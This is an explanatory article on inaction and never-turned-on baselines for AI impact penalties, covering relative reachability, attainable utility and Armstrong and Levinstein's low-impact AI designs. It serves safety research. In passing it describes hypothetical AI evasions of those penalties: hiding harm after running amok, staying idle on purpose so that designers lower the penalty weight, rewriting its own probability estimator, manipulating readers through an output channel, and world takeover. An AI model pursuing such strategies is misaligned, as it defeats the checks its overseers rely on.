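# Inaction and "Never Turned On" Baselines for Measuring an AI's Impact

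## What an inaction baseline is and why an impact measure needs one

In AI safety research, an impact measure is a rule that lowers an AI system's score when the system changes the world more than its task requires. To measure change, the rule needs a reference point, called the baseline. An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the AI had done nothing since it started. The closely related never-turned-on baseline is the state the world would be in if nobody had ever activated the AI. Both are hypothetical, so the designer or the AI has to work out what they would look like. Most work on these baselines comes from reinforcement learning, where a program (the "agent") chooses one action per time step and learns to maximize a numerical reward.

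### A box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual illustration. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Suppose the designer gives the robot 50 points for delivery and subtracts one point per step. The straight route takes 8 steps and smashes the vase, for a score of 42. The detour takes 10 steps and scores 40, so the robot smashes the vase. The robot works as designed, but its reward doesn't count the vase, so it will smash the vase for any saving on the task, however tiny.

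Subtracting points for broken vases would not protect the room's electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. This resembles the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state all the things an action leaves unchanged. Amodei and colleagues give a reason to expect unlisted changes, or side effects, to be bad on average. The room may already reflect what people want, so a disturbance is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. A general penalty on change is therefore attractive even when nobody can name the changes in advance.

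Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the charge as a term that the agent loses at every time step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The next state is sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same time step. The deviation measure d quantifies the difference between these two states, and β sets the weight of that difference. In the example above, the detour scores higher once the total penalty for the broken vase exceeds two points.

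The penalty applies to the task as well as to side effects, since delivering the box is also a change. The choice of β therefore has to determine which changes are worth making. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the omelette can't be made without breaking eggs. A well-chosen β makes the penalty larger than the small gain from a shortcut and smaller than the large reward for the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however large its reward. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) propose a trade-off of the same form for far more powerful systems, U = u − μR, where u represents the task and R the impact.

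The formula doesn't specify the baseline s′ or the deviation measure d, and a designer can change either without changing the other. Separating them helps with diagnosis. When an agent with an impact penalty misbehaves, the fault may be in what it compares the world with or in how it scores the difference, and each fault needs a different fix. Naiff and Goel's review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), lists a third component, the model the AI uses to predict the effects of its actions.

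### Which world to count from

The obvious baseline is the starting state, s′ₜ = s₀, which is the world as the agent found it. This works in a room where only the agent moves, but not in most places, because they also change on their own.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. When the agent starts, a dish is travelling along the belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the world permanently differs from the starting state, so an agent measured against that state is penalized even if it was only crossing the restaurant. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. This is interference: stopping a change that would have happened without the agent, because the baseline counts it as a deviation. In a gridworld version (a small simulated grid of squares), agents with a starting-state baseline and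 either of the two main deviation measures described below removed the dish. An agent with no impact penalty mostly left it alone, so here the safety penalty itself caused the harm.

The inaction baseline removes that penalty. It is the state the world would reach after t steps if the agent started at s₀ and took a no-op (an action that stands for doing nothing) at every step. A simulated continuation like this is called a rollout. Naiff and Goel write the baseline as s′ₜ = T∅ᵗ(s₀), meaning the do-nothing transition applied t times to the starting state. Where chance plays a part, the baseline is a probability distribution over states. In the restaurant, the customer eats the sushi in the rollout too, so the dish is gone from both worlds, the difference is zero, and the agent has no reason to touch it. In the sushi test, every penalty with this baseline came close to the best possible score.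 The never-turned-on baseline also gives a difference of zero, because the customer would have eaten even if there had been no agent.

Amodei and colleagues sketched the idea in 2016, with a comparison policy under which a robot "just stood in place". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) reported that most existing approaches to side effects used an inaction baseline.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), distinguish the baselines by what each assumes about how the environment came to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that the state itself is already in good order, while the inaction baseline assumes that the processes running at the start are. The restaurant fits the second assumption because the serving of meals deserves protection there, and preserving a dish uneaten has no value.

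The same paper introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only. It was meant to stop offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own earlier work, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on the method that uses it. Amodei and colleagues warned that ceasing to act can be "anything but passive" when a robot is halfway across the room carrying a heavy box, and this warning applies to the stepwise baseline. The inaction baseline mostly avoids the problem, since a robot that has done nothing from the start never picked up the box.

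### Idle, or never there

So far the no-op rollout and the world without activation have given the same answer. They do not always.

A warehouse robot that stands parked in an aisle and executes only no-ops still affects what people do. Forklift drivers steer around it, a manager who expects it to start work any minute cancels two temporary pickers, and somebody walks over to look at the battery. All of this happens in the no-op rollout, so an impact measure with an inaction baseline doesn't penalize the robot for it. If the baseline is instead a world where no robot ever arrived, the aisle is clear and the two pickers are at work. Against this second baseline, even an idle robot has an impact, and it may be unable to undo some of the effects, such as the cancelled shifts.

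The two baselines can favour opposite actions. Suppose the robot could roll out of the aisle into a storage bay. If the baseline is the world without a robot, the move would lower the penalty, because it would bring the warehouse closer to that world. But a deviation measure that counts every difference would penalise the move if the baseline is the world with an idle robot in the aisle.

Krakovna and colleagues note that inaction can be defined in several ways, including the AI never going into service, and they choose the no-op policy. They assume that a no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. This assumption is harmless in their gridworlds, where nothing reacts to a stationary agent, but false in a warehouse full of people, who do react to one. In a later paper from the same group, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues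 (2020) acknowledge that switching an agent off is not easy to express as a policy when the environment has no no-op, and they leave the choice of baseline policy to future work. Naiff and Goel use the term "initial inaction baseline" both for never putting the AI into service and for the no-op policy. Their example of inaction for a system that produces text is an empty string.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes an agent that does nothing from one that is never deployed. Its model has a table of transition probabilities for each action the agent can take, and an extra table, P∅, for how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent. In its example from the computer game Minecraft, doing nothing is one of the player's ordinary actions, while P∅ describes the game with no AI player in it. This approach seems right wherever people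 respond to a machine's presence, but it leaves open which probabilities belong in P∅.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline falls between the parked robot and the absent one. The machine exists but the signal to start it fails, so a robot that never started would still block the aisle. They suggest removing the effects of mere existence by sealing the AI in a box, which is not possible for a robot that works among people. People outside the box cannot see whether the AI is running, so any visible impact comes from its decisions.

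### Two ways to measure the difference

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) stand for the reachability of state y from state x. In a deterministic world with no time discounting, R is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 otherwise. The measure 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ) then jumps to its maximum at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no additional penalty for breaking a hundred.

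Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed as a remedy, looks at every state the world could be in:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

For each state s in the set S of all states, the loss is its reachability from the baseline state minus its reachability from the current state. Gains in reachability count as zero, and the measure is the average loss over all |S| states.

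The appendix of their paper uses the example of a room with two vases, which has four possible states. The table shows how reachable each state (rows) is from three of the four states (columns).

| State to reach | From both intact | From only vase 1 broken | From only vase 2 broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
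| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent has broken vase 1 and both vases are intact in the baseline, the agent can no longer reach two of the four states: the one with both vases intact and the one with only vase 2 broken. The penalty is 2/4, or 1/2. Breaking the second vase as well would raise it to 3/4, so the measure responds to the amount of damage. With a discount factor γ for each step needed to reach a state, the penalty for breaking one vase becomes (1 + γ)/4, which approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

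Now suppose that, in the same room, a draught would have toppled vase 2 if the agent had stayed idle. The agent shut the window but knocked over vase 1 on the way. The baseline state is now "only vase 2 broken". Only one state is reachable from there but not from the current state, so the penalty is 1/4. The penalty for the same broken vase is half as large as before because a vase would also have broken without the agent's actions.

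Attainable utility, the measure of Turner and his co-authors, replaces "which states can the agent reach?" with "how well could the agent do at various goals?". In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ)|

The reward functions in the set 𝓡 need not relate to the task, and Vᵣ(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect from state s if r were its goal. The vertical bars make gains count as well as losses. In the draught example, with four goals that each give one point for reaching one of the four states, the penalty rises from 1/4 to 1/2, since the agent is now also penalized for a state that it can reach and the baseline agent could not. Penalizing gains discourages an agent from amassing power, as Naiff and Goel point out, but it can also hinder improvements that people would welcome, a drawback that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge.

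### What happens by default

A baseline does not have to describe how things ought to go. In a comment on Krakovna's 2020 forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which she published as Vika, adamShimi observed that the baseline is what should happen in some examples and something terrible in others, such as a car running over a pedestrian. This raises the question of whether an impact measure should evaluate the baseline and penalize departures from it only when it is good.

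Krakovna replied that the baseline represents "what happens by default", not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen would usually require people to provide information about each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. When adamShimi answered that killing someone by not acting still feels different from not killing them, Krakovna compared doing nothing to never being deployed. If the agent isn't deployed and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

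If a pipe in the warehouse is about to flood the aisle, the flood is part of the baseline, so a robot that lets it happen gets no penalty. A robot that closes the valve may even be penalized under attainable utility, which penalizes gains. Krakovna's position is still coherent, because the penalty is only half of the formula. If someone wants the robot to watch the pipes, that belongs in the task reward r. But a penalty of zero then doesn't show that the robot acted safely. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise one always represents a safe policy.

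## A switch that might fail: Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AI

A programmer can get the inaction baseline in a gridworld by rerunning the simulator with no-ops, but nobody can rerun the real world without the AI. A designer who wants to measure a powerful system against the never-turned-on baseline has to say what sort of event "the AI was never turned on" is, and how the AI could assign probabilities to its consequences. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on this from 2012 in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Armstrong and Levinstein gathered the results in a paper dated 2015, which appeared online in 2017, when Armstrong announced it in the post *Paper on reduced impact ideas*.

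### From a disciple to a wire

The series starts from the remark, in Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), that a superintelligent AI's goal is the most important fact about any world that contains it. If that goal is to cover the universe in smiley faces, it hardly matters who the next president is. Conversely, an AI has a reduced impact if knowing its goal is not especially important and the world would be much the same without the AI.

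Armstrong defined "a world without the AI" using a chance event that could stop the AI from affecting the world. In the 2012 version, a "master" AI's only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI that will act in the world. The code travels down a wire, and a random event occasionally erases it on the way. The world without the AI is the one where the code is erased.

According to Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), this design is roundabout because it is "asking for trouble" to make a working AI imagine a universe in which nobody turned it on. With a master and a disciple, the master only has to predict a random process thirty minutes ahead, which in this version has even odds, like a coin toss.

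By November of that year, Armstrong had dropped the disciple. In his *Reduced impact AI* (2013), an electron travelling down a wire turns on the AI itself, with a tiny chance of failure. This is simpler, but it loses the earlier advantage because the AI now has to take seriously a hypothetical in which it does not exist. Armstrong therefore had to forbid it to reason from the fact that it exists.

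The paper uses the same switch. A signal crosses an unstable gas that has a very small chance of blocking it. Armstrong and Levinstein write X for the event that the signal gets through and the AI turns on, and ¬X ("not X") for the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. Krakovna and colleagues use the opposite notation, with X meaning that the AI is never turned on.

The wire has to be unreliable because the probability of an outcome V given ¬X is the probability of V and ¬X together, divided by the probability of ¬X. If the AI were certain to start, this would mean dividing by zero. Any chance of failure above zero is enough. Suppose the signal fails once in a million times and a certain share price rises in half of those failures. The conditional probability of a rise is 0.0000005/0.000001, or 1/2. If the wire instead fails one time in ten and the price still rises in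 half of the failures, the probability is 0.05/0.1, again 1/2. P(X) can therefore be close to 1, so the AI will almost always start, as its designers want.

Armstrong and Levinstein leave two complications to other work. Operators who see the AI fail to start would probably try again, and a causal comparison might work better than a conditional one.

The wire would be of little use if reporters were standing around the machine, because nothing the AI did could then lower the penalty. The AI is therefore sealed in a room that hides it, so that it has the option of leaving no trace. The room is not meant to contain it. In the November 2013 post, Armstrong assumes that the AI can move about and has enough tools to do whatever it wants. After an hour, the operators overwrite the AI's mind and give the room "a vigorous shake".

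A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* asked how the approach improves on ordinary boxing. Another replied that an ordinary box works against the AI's goals, so it weakens as the AI becomes more capable, whereas added capability helps an AI whose goal is low impact to achieve it. That seems right, provided R measures what people mean by impact.

### Why the task reward needs a ceiling

Armstrong and Levinstein require the task score u in the formula U = u − μR to have an upper bound, and they want the AI to be able to approach that bound fairly easily.

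Bounding u limits the penalty the AI will accept. Suppose u ranges from 0 to 1, and doing nothing scores 0 with no penalty. Then no plan with a penalty μR above 1 can beat doing nothing, however well it does at the task. If u counted paperclips without limit, enough paperclips could outweigh any penalty.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, used this argument in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected there that a huge penalty function over the state of the world would produce an AI that exerts a great deal of power to keep the world on its old course. Christiano answered that the AI can always choose to do nothing, so it will never expect to incur a penalty of more than 1. If large-scale interventions reliably incur a larger penalty than that, it won't attempt them. The reply is sound, but it depends on an R that is close to zero for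 inaction, high for every dangerous plan, and moderate for at least one useful plan. Armstrong and Levinstein offer several candidates.

### Billions of variables

Any event moves some particles, and those changes spread, so at the level of atoms the world given X always differs from the world given ¬X. Worse, a fully detailed world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so it has probability zero under one of the two conditions, and comparing its two probabilities gives no information.

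Armstrong and Levinstein's first remedy is coarse-graining, which means sorting worlds into cells and ignoring differences within a cell. They describe each world by a long list of variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on every variable. With V standing for a full set of values, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

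R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

The list of variables has to leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on. It can't include the AI's own electricity use, but it can include a whole county's if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The variables don't need careful definitions. "The Shanghai close" could be defined as the output of a particular wire, which would carry blanks or noise in a world without a stock exchange. This makes the approach much easier than writing down human values, where a small error in a definition could be disastrous.

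Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the number of variables for safety. They want millions or billions, so that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. They concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set every variable to whatever it liked, so the penalty has to prevent it from taking control in the first place. They also picture the permitted region as a box around the ¬X point and say only that it "hopefully" lies within the safe zone. Marklund and colleagues place the paper among works that use a baseline to measure impact and not to judge performance. As a result, R doesn't measure whether worlds close to ¬X are good.

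Adding variables can make the formula more lenient. Armstrong and Levinstein give no numerical example, so this one is not theirs. Suppose n variables act like independent fair coins when the AI is off. There are 2ⁿ cells, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the AI makes one variable always come up heads, half of the cells become impossible and the other half double in probability, so every cell's probability changes by 2⁻ⁿ. The penalty R for the same action therefore halves with each added variable, from 1/2 with one variable to about 0.001 with ten and about one in a billion with thirty.

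Total variation, a standard alternative, is half the sum of the changes over all the cells. Here it is ½ × 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ, or 1/2, for any number of variables. The table compares the two measures when there are ten variables and the AI fixes some of them.

| Variables fixed, out of ten | Largest change in any cell | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.969 |
| 9 | 0.499 | 0.998 |
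| 10 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With a thousand variables, an AI that determines nine hundred of them and leaves a hundred alone gets an R of only about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Including predictable variables doesn't fix this. If Io is certain to keep its usual speed and the AI stops it, the change in each cell is still only 2⁻ⁿ when the list also has n coin-like variables. A designer could double μ for every variable added, but real variables are neither independent nor evenly balanced, so nobody would know the right multiplier.

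The fault lies in the deviation measure, not the baseline. Both earlier posts added up the differences over all worlds, which with equal weights gives twice the total variation, so the problem began when the maximum replaced the sum. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that softer versions of their norm could work. Total variation has a different weakness, shown in the last column. After the AI fixes five variables, the penalty is already near its limit, so fixing the other five adds little to it. The simplest reachability measure failed in the same way after the first broken vase.

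Naiff and Goel restate the proposal, taking the maximum over variables instead of cells, so R is the expected size of the largest gap between the actual world and the baseline on any one variable. That fits the idea that a single tripped alarm should be enough. But if the baseline is an independent random draw, at least one of ten coin-like variables will differ from it 99.9% of the time, even if the AI does nothing. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article by Yudkowsky, describes the general failure, in which every action already has the maximum impact score, so the score can't steer the AI towards any of them.

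Armstrong tried another condition in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015). For every combination of values, the probability given X divided by the probability given ¬X has to stay between 1/100 and 100. If the AI fixes the outcome of one coin, half of these ratios become zero, so it fails the test whether there are ten variables or ten billion. An AI that raises the chance of heads from 50% to 90% on two coins produces ratios between 0.04 and 3.24, which pass. On three coins the lowest ratio is 0.008, which fails. This test catches the thousand-variable takeover that the maximum misses, but it also forbids any harmless act that makes a previously possible combination impossible.

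### How much it matters to know X

The second family of measures returns to the intuition of 2012. If the AI has a low impact, learning whether it was turned on shouldn't tell anyone much about things they care about. Armstrong and Levinstein take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions (rules that give each possible world a score) and a large set 𝓕 of facts that are compatible with both X and ¬X:

R = max |E(u′|S, X) − E(u′|S, ¬X)|

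E stands for the expected value. The maximum runs over every utility function u′ in 𝒰 and every selection S of facts from 𝓕.

Conditioning on the facts prevents good and bad effects from cancelling out. Imagine an AI that makes a town better off by 10 points if Alice wins an election and worse off by 10 if Bob wins, with each equally likely to win. Learning X changes the town's expected welfare by zero when the winner is unknown, but by 10 once we know that Alice won. R takes the larger figure.

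To choose 𝒰, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest asking the AI or some other superintelligence for a class of functions that probably contains everything humans may care about, then adding others as a precaution. Functions that depend directly on whether the AI was on must be excluded. Choosing functions this way makes the measure far more sensitive to what matters than a list of air pressures would, but it requires trust in whatever system picks them. Armstrong and Levinstein also don't give the functions a common scale, which the formula needs because multiplying a utility function by a thousand leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but multiplies its contribution to R by a thousand.

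Attainable utility, which came later, also uses a set of goals, but it measures how well the agent could achieve each one, while R measures how well each goal is likely to fare in the world that results. An AI that quietly acquired a bank and never touched the money would score high on attainable utility but might score close to zero on R.

### Leaving no trace

Suppose someone lived in nineteenth-century London and left no surviving record. Given a partial description of this person, nobody today could tell whether they existed. Armstrong and Levinstein treat this as a clear case of low impact. Their third proposal is to judge an AI's impact by whether a future investigator could tell that it had ever been on.

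The investigator, P, is a hypothetical version of the AI's own limited probability estimator, P′, with unlimited time and memory. The AI can't run P, but it can estimate P's results, as a student can guess that a professor would solve a problem the student can't. P takes a slice of the future as evidence, say everything fifty years from now, and compares its probability given X and given ¬X. Ideally the two probabilities would be equal.

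An investigator with unlimited powers and the whole slice might always find some trace of the AI, however careful it was. The paper therefore gives P a growing random sample of the data. R is the smallest proportion of the slice at which the expected likelihood ratio, in one direction or the other, exceeds 10, a threshold Armstrong and Levinstein call somewhat arbitrary. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence given X divided by its probability given ¬X. If the AI changes the world drastically, a tiny sample is enough to pass the threshold.

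The following numbers, again not from the paper, show a problem with the sign. Suppose the slice contains 10,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each with even odds if the AI was never on. A clumsy AI shifts each fact to 60% "yes". When the AI is on, the expected ratio for one fact is 0.6 × (0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × (0.4/0.5) = 1.04. The expected ratio for n facts is 1.04ⁿ, which first exceeds 10 at n = 59, so R is 59/10,000 = 0.0059. A subtle AI shifts each fact to only 51%, which gives an expected ratio of 1.0004 per fact. P then needs 5,758 facts, and R is 0.5758.

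So R rises as the impact falls. Using R directly in U = u − μR would penalize the subtle AI almost a hundred times as much as the clumsy one and reward the AI for being conspicuous. Using 1 − R as the penalty, and setting R to 1 if the ratio never reaches 10, fixes this. The error looks like a slip in the notation, since Armstrong and Levinstein describe R in words as the amount of information P needs for detection. *Reduced impact AI* had the right sign because it penalized the AI for the expected ratio itself.

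A commenter on that post raised a more serious worry, that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate the art, the people and their memories, and also overtake the light that had already left the solar system. He liked the commenter's suggestion of inspecting two slices, at fifty and sixty years, and proposed covering the whole interval between them. Neither version examines the first 49 years, so the proposal relies on the harm done in them being too hard to hide. If the AI does manage to hide that harm, it adds nothing to R.

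### Comparing the two futures as a whole

The measures so far require somebody to choose variables, goals or a date. The last is meant to avoid such choices by comparing the general shape of the two probability distributions. Without a powerful AI, many futures are possible, so probability is spread widely. An unconstrained AI with a goal would concentrate it on the worlds that suit the goal. A designer could require the averages, variances and peaks of the two distributions to match. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an AI might produce a distribution that matches in all these respects but still consists of worlds optimized for u.

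The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each world, take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over worlds drawn from the first distribution. In every world drawn from the ¬X distribution, the switch has failed. Such a world has probability zero given X, so the ratio is infinite, and so is the divergence. Swapping the two distributions also gives infinity. An AI that sits still for an hour therefore gets the same infinite score as one that dismantles the Earth, which is an extreme form of Arbital's problem.

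Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded measures instead, such as bounded Bregman divergences, a family that includes the squared distance between two distributions. They say it remains to be seen whether these will work. A bound alone is not enough. No fully detailed world is possible both given X and given ¬X, so the squared distance is the sum of the squared probabilities given X plus the same sum given ¬X. The AI can't affect the second sum, but it can lower the first by making its own future as unpredictable as possible, so a catastrophe with sufficiently random details would be measured as low impact.

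Coarse-graining is a better fix for the infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence than the bounded alternative. In the coin example, the cells no longer record whether the switch worked. If the AI fixes k of the n variables, each cell that remains possible becomes 2ᵏ times as probable as it was under ¬X, so the divergence of the X distribution from the ¬X distribution is k bits. Fixing one variable gives 1 bit and fixing nine hundred gives 900, however long the list. No other measure tried here avoids both fading and levelling off. The divergence is still infinite if the AI brings about any combination of values that was impossible without it, and the divergence in the other direction is infinite if the AI fixes even one coin.

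### Finding a value for μ

Even with a good R, the designers still have to choose its weight, μ. The obvious procedure is to start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it step by step until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this may not be safe. The designers might take a million steps through the range where nothing happens, and the next step could take them past the useful range into the dangerous one.

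A made-up case shows when that would happen. The AI has three options: do nothing, do the job modestly for u = 0.9, or take over the world and do it perfectly for u = 1. The modest plan has R = 0.2 and the takeover has R = 1. The AI prefers the modest plan to doing nothing when μ is below 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and to the takeover when μ is above 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Any μ between those values is safe, and designers who lower μ from a high value will reach 4.5 first.

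If the modest plan instead has R = 0.95, the AI would choose it over doing nothing only if μ were below about 0.947, and over the takeover only if μ were above 0.1/0.05 = 2. No value of μ satisfies both conditions. The AI does nothing when μ is above 1 and takes over when μ is below 1.

Armstrong and Levinstein think cases like the second may be common. Once people know that a superintelligent AI has done anything at all, the news spreads and might affect the development of AI, economic policy and even philosophy. A modest job could then have nearly as high an R as a drastic one, and there may be no safe value of μ. Their main answer is to exempt the intended effect from the penalty. The made-up case also shows why they want a ceiling on u that is easy to approach. If the modest plan earned 0.99, the takeover would earn only 0.01 more, and μ would again have a safe range, between 0.2 and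 about 1.04.

The search for μ could go wrong. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* pointed out that if the designers lower μ whenever the AI sits idle, the AI has a reason to stay idle until μ is too low to restrain it. Armstrong had mentioned the same danger of "deliberate inaction" in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. He also claimed there that the method has an advantage, because a smarter AI can foresee more of its effects, which raises its estimate of R and makes it more likely to do nothing. This is reassuring if an AI turns out smarter than its designers expected, but it also means they can't simply reuse a value of μ found with one system for the next.

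A value that is safe for one AI is also not guaranteed to be safe for many. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, which they call a patch.

The same form of trade-off is still used where the stakes are lower. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a harm rate from the expected outcome of an action, with harm measured against a reference action. One of its examples is early-stage patients, for whom surgery may be worse than a less invasive treatment. It interprets β as a risk-aversion factor, so choosing β means deciding how much risk of harm to accept for a better outcome. A hospital could test several values of β on past records before treating anyone, but the designers of a superintelligent AI would have no such records.

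### A penalty the AI could rewrite

The remaining difficulty, which would exist even with a perfect R and a perfect μ, is that R isn't a utility function. A utility function gives a score to each possible world, but R's value also depends on the probabilities that the AI calculates. Two AIs could bring about the same world and get different penalties because they made different predictions.

This lets the AI reduce the penalty by altering the estimator P′, as well as by changing the world less. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* described the extreme case, in which the AI alters its probability module so that every probability is zero. R is then zero for any plan, and the AI is free to optimize the universe. Armstrong assumed in that post that the AI could not directly change its own components, though he admitted that an AI with manipulators could hack itself.

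The paper doesn't rely on that assumption. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the argument that self-modification shouldn't matter, because an AI committed to low impact would make sure that its later versions had a low impact too. They aren't fully reassured, because the commitment depends on how P′ is defined. If the program refers to "the output of that box over there", the AI can technically keep the commitment while physically rebuilding the box. They want an abstract definition instead. The 2013 post had proposed one, writing the code of the probability module into the definition of R. This would make U a proper utility function, since the penalty for a world would no longer depend on what the AI currently believes.

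The repair has two weak points. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if another part of the AI processes the data before P′ receives it, a change in that part can alter R while the code of P′ stays the same. The second weak point is that a frozen module doesn't improve as the rest of the system learns. The AI could come to predict consequences that the module can't, and it would incur no penalty for them. Naiff and Goel handle the problem by assuming that the agent does not tamper with its own model of the world, and they compare such tampering to the wider problem of agents that interfere with their own reward.

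Armstrong and Levinstein attribute these problems to a more general instability. They cite Stephen Omohundro's argument that an agent whose goal is not a utility function will try to change the goal if it can. The sum of a stable and an unstable goal is unstable, so U = u − μR is unstable because R is, even if u is as simple as making one paperclip. They leave open what such a goal would become once the AI began to modify itself, and whether it would keep the low-impact part.

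## Getting useful work from an AI held to the world without it

A penalty for departing from the never-turned-on baseline applies to success as well as harm. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and an AI must aim a laser to deflect it. If the AI had stayed off, the asteroid would have hit, so deflecting it is an enormous deviation from the baseline. An AI with a heavy penalty would either give the wrong coordinates or give the right ones and then try to bring about the destruction it had just prevented. Lowering μ, the weight of the penalty, enough to permit the rescue could also permit catastrophes of similar size.

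Armstrong and Levinstein point out that designers can't list every harm in advance but usually know which benefit they want. They therefore change the two worlds that R compares, one where the AI turns on (X) and one where it stays off (¬X). If the benefit appears in both worlds, or in neither, it adds nothing to R.

### A message outside the penalty

The oldest version comes from *Reduced impact AI*, where the threat is a comet. The AI sends a message, O, down an output wire. If the AI stays off, the wire is connected to a noisy gas, and random fluctuations in the gas type a message instead. Any message could come out this way, so it makes sense to ask what the world would be like if the AI had been off and the same message had appeared by chance. With V again standing for a full set of values of the chosen variables, the penalty becomes:

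R = max |P(V|X, O) − P(V|¬X, O)|

Suppose the coordinates are eight digits long. The gas types the right digits only once in a hundred million attempts, but as with the failing switch, the rarity doesn't matter. Whenever it does, the crew enters the digits, the laser fires and the comet is vaporised. The same happens when the AI sends them, so the comet's destruction adds nothing to R. If the AI then steered a second comet at the Earth to restore the old outcome, R would rise, because the Earth survives in the comparison world. R would also rise if the AI copied itself onto another computer, because the gas typing eight digits doesn't create such a copy.

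Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, found a flaw in the first version. Someone who knew that the switch had failed and then saw a coherent message would suspect that something else, such as a cosmic ray, had started the AI, rather than that the gas had typed the message. The comparison world would then contain a running AI. Armstrong therefore replaced O on the ¬X side with Õ, the same message with the added condition that the gas typed it.

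A commenter doubted that this would work for long messages. Random bits produce a given one-kilobyte message with probability 2⁻⁸¹⁹², or about 1 in 10²⁴⁶⁶. Almost any other explanation for the message is more likely, including aliens who control the gas as a prank. An AI that measured its impact against a world with such aliens might behave strangely. The commenter suggested keeping messages very short, if necessary by asking for one bit at a time.

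The greater danger is the message itself. Everything that follows from people reading O also happens in the comparison world, so R does not penalize it. An eight-digit message gives the AI little room to cause harm, though another commenter imagined it aiming the laser so that a smaller comet hit a particular city. A page of text could contain a program for somebody to run, or an argument for letting the AI out. Armstrong accepted this and described the design as a "no back channels" AI, whose only unsafe part is the output channel. He also considered penalizing effects through the channel less heavily instead of exempting them entirely.

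*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a safer way to get answers from an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In the paper's "counterfactual Oracle" design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later checks it against what happened. The Oracle is rewarded only for these hidden answers, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader.

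One test of the idea used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6, with a published prediction of 6, therefore earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict profits in a world where nobody saw its answer. This limitation matters when people change the outcome by acting on the answer, but not for the comet, whose position doesn't depend on anyone reading a forecast.

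### A lucky stock tip

The designers can instead arrange for a similar message to appear when the AI is off, rather than exempting the AI's message. In Armstrong's *The AI, the best human advisor* (July 2015), the box also contains a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain. If the AI doesn't send a message, the emulation does, so a coherent message no longer reveals that the AI was on. But a low-impact AI would then imitate the emulation and give equally mediocre advice. Armstrong's solution was to compare only worlds in which the advice worked. In his example, the users want to make ten million dollars in a year, and the emulation has a 0.1% chance of telling them how.

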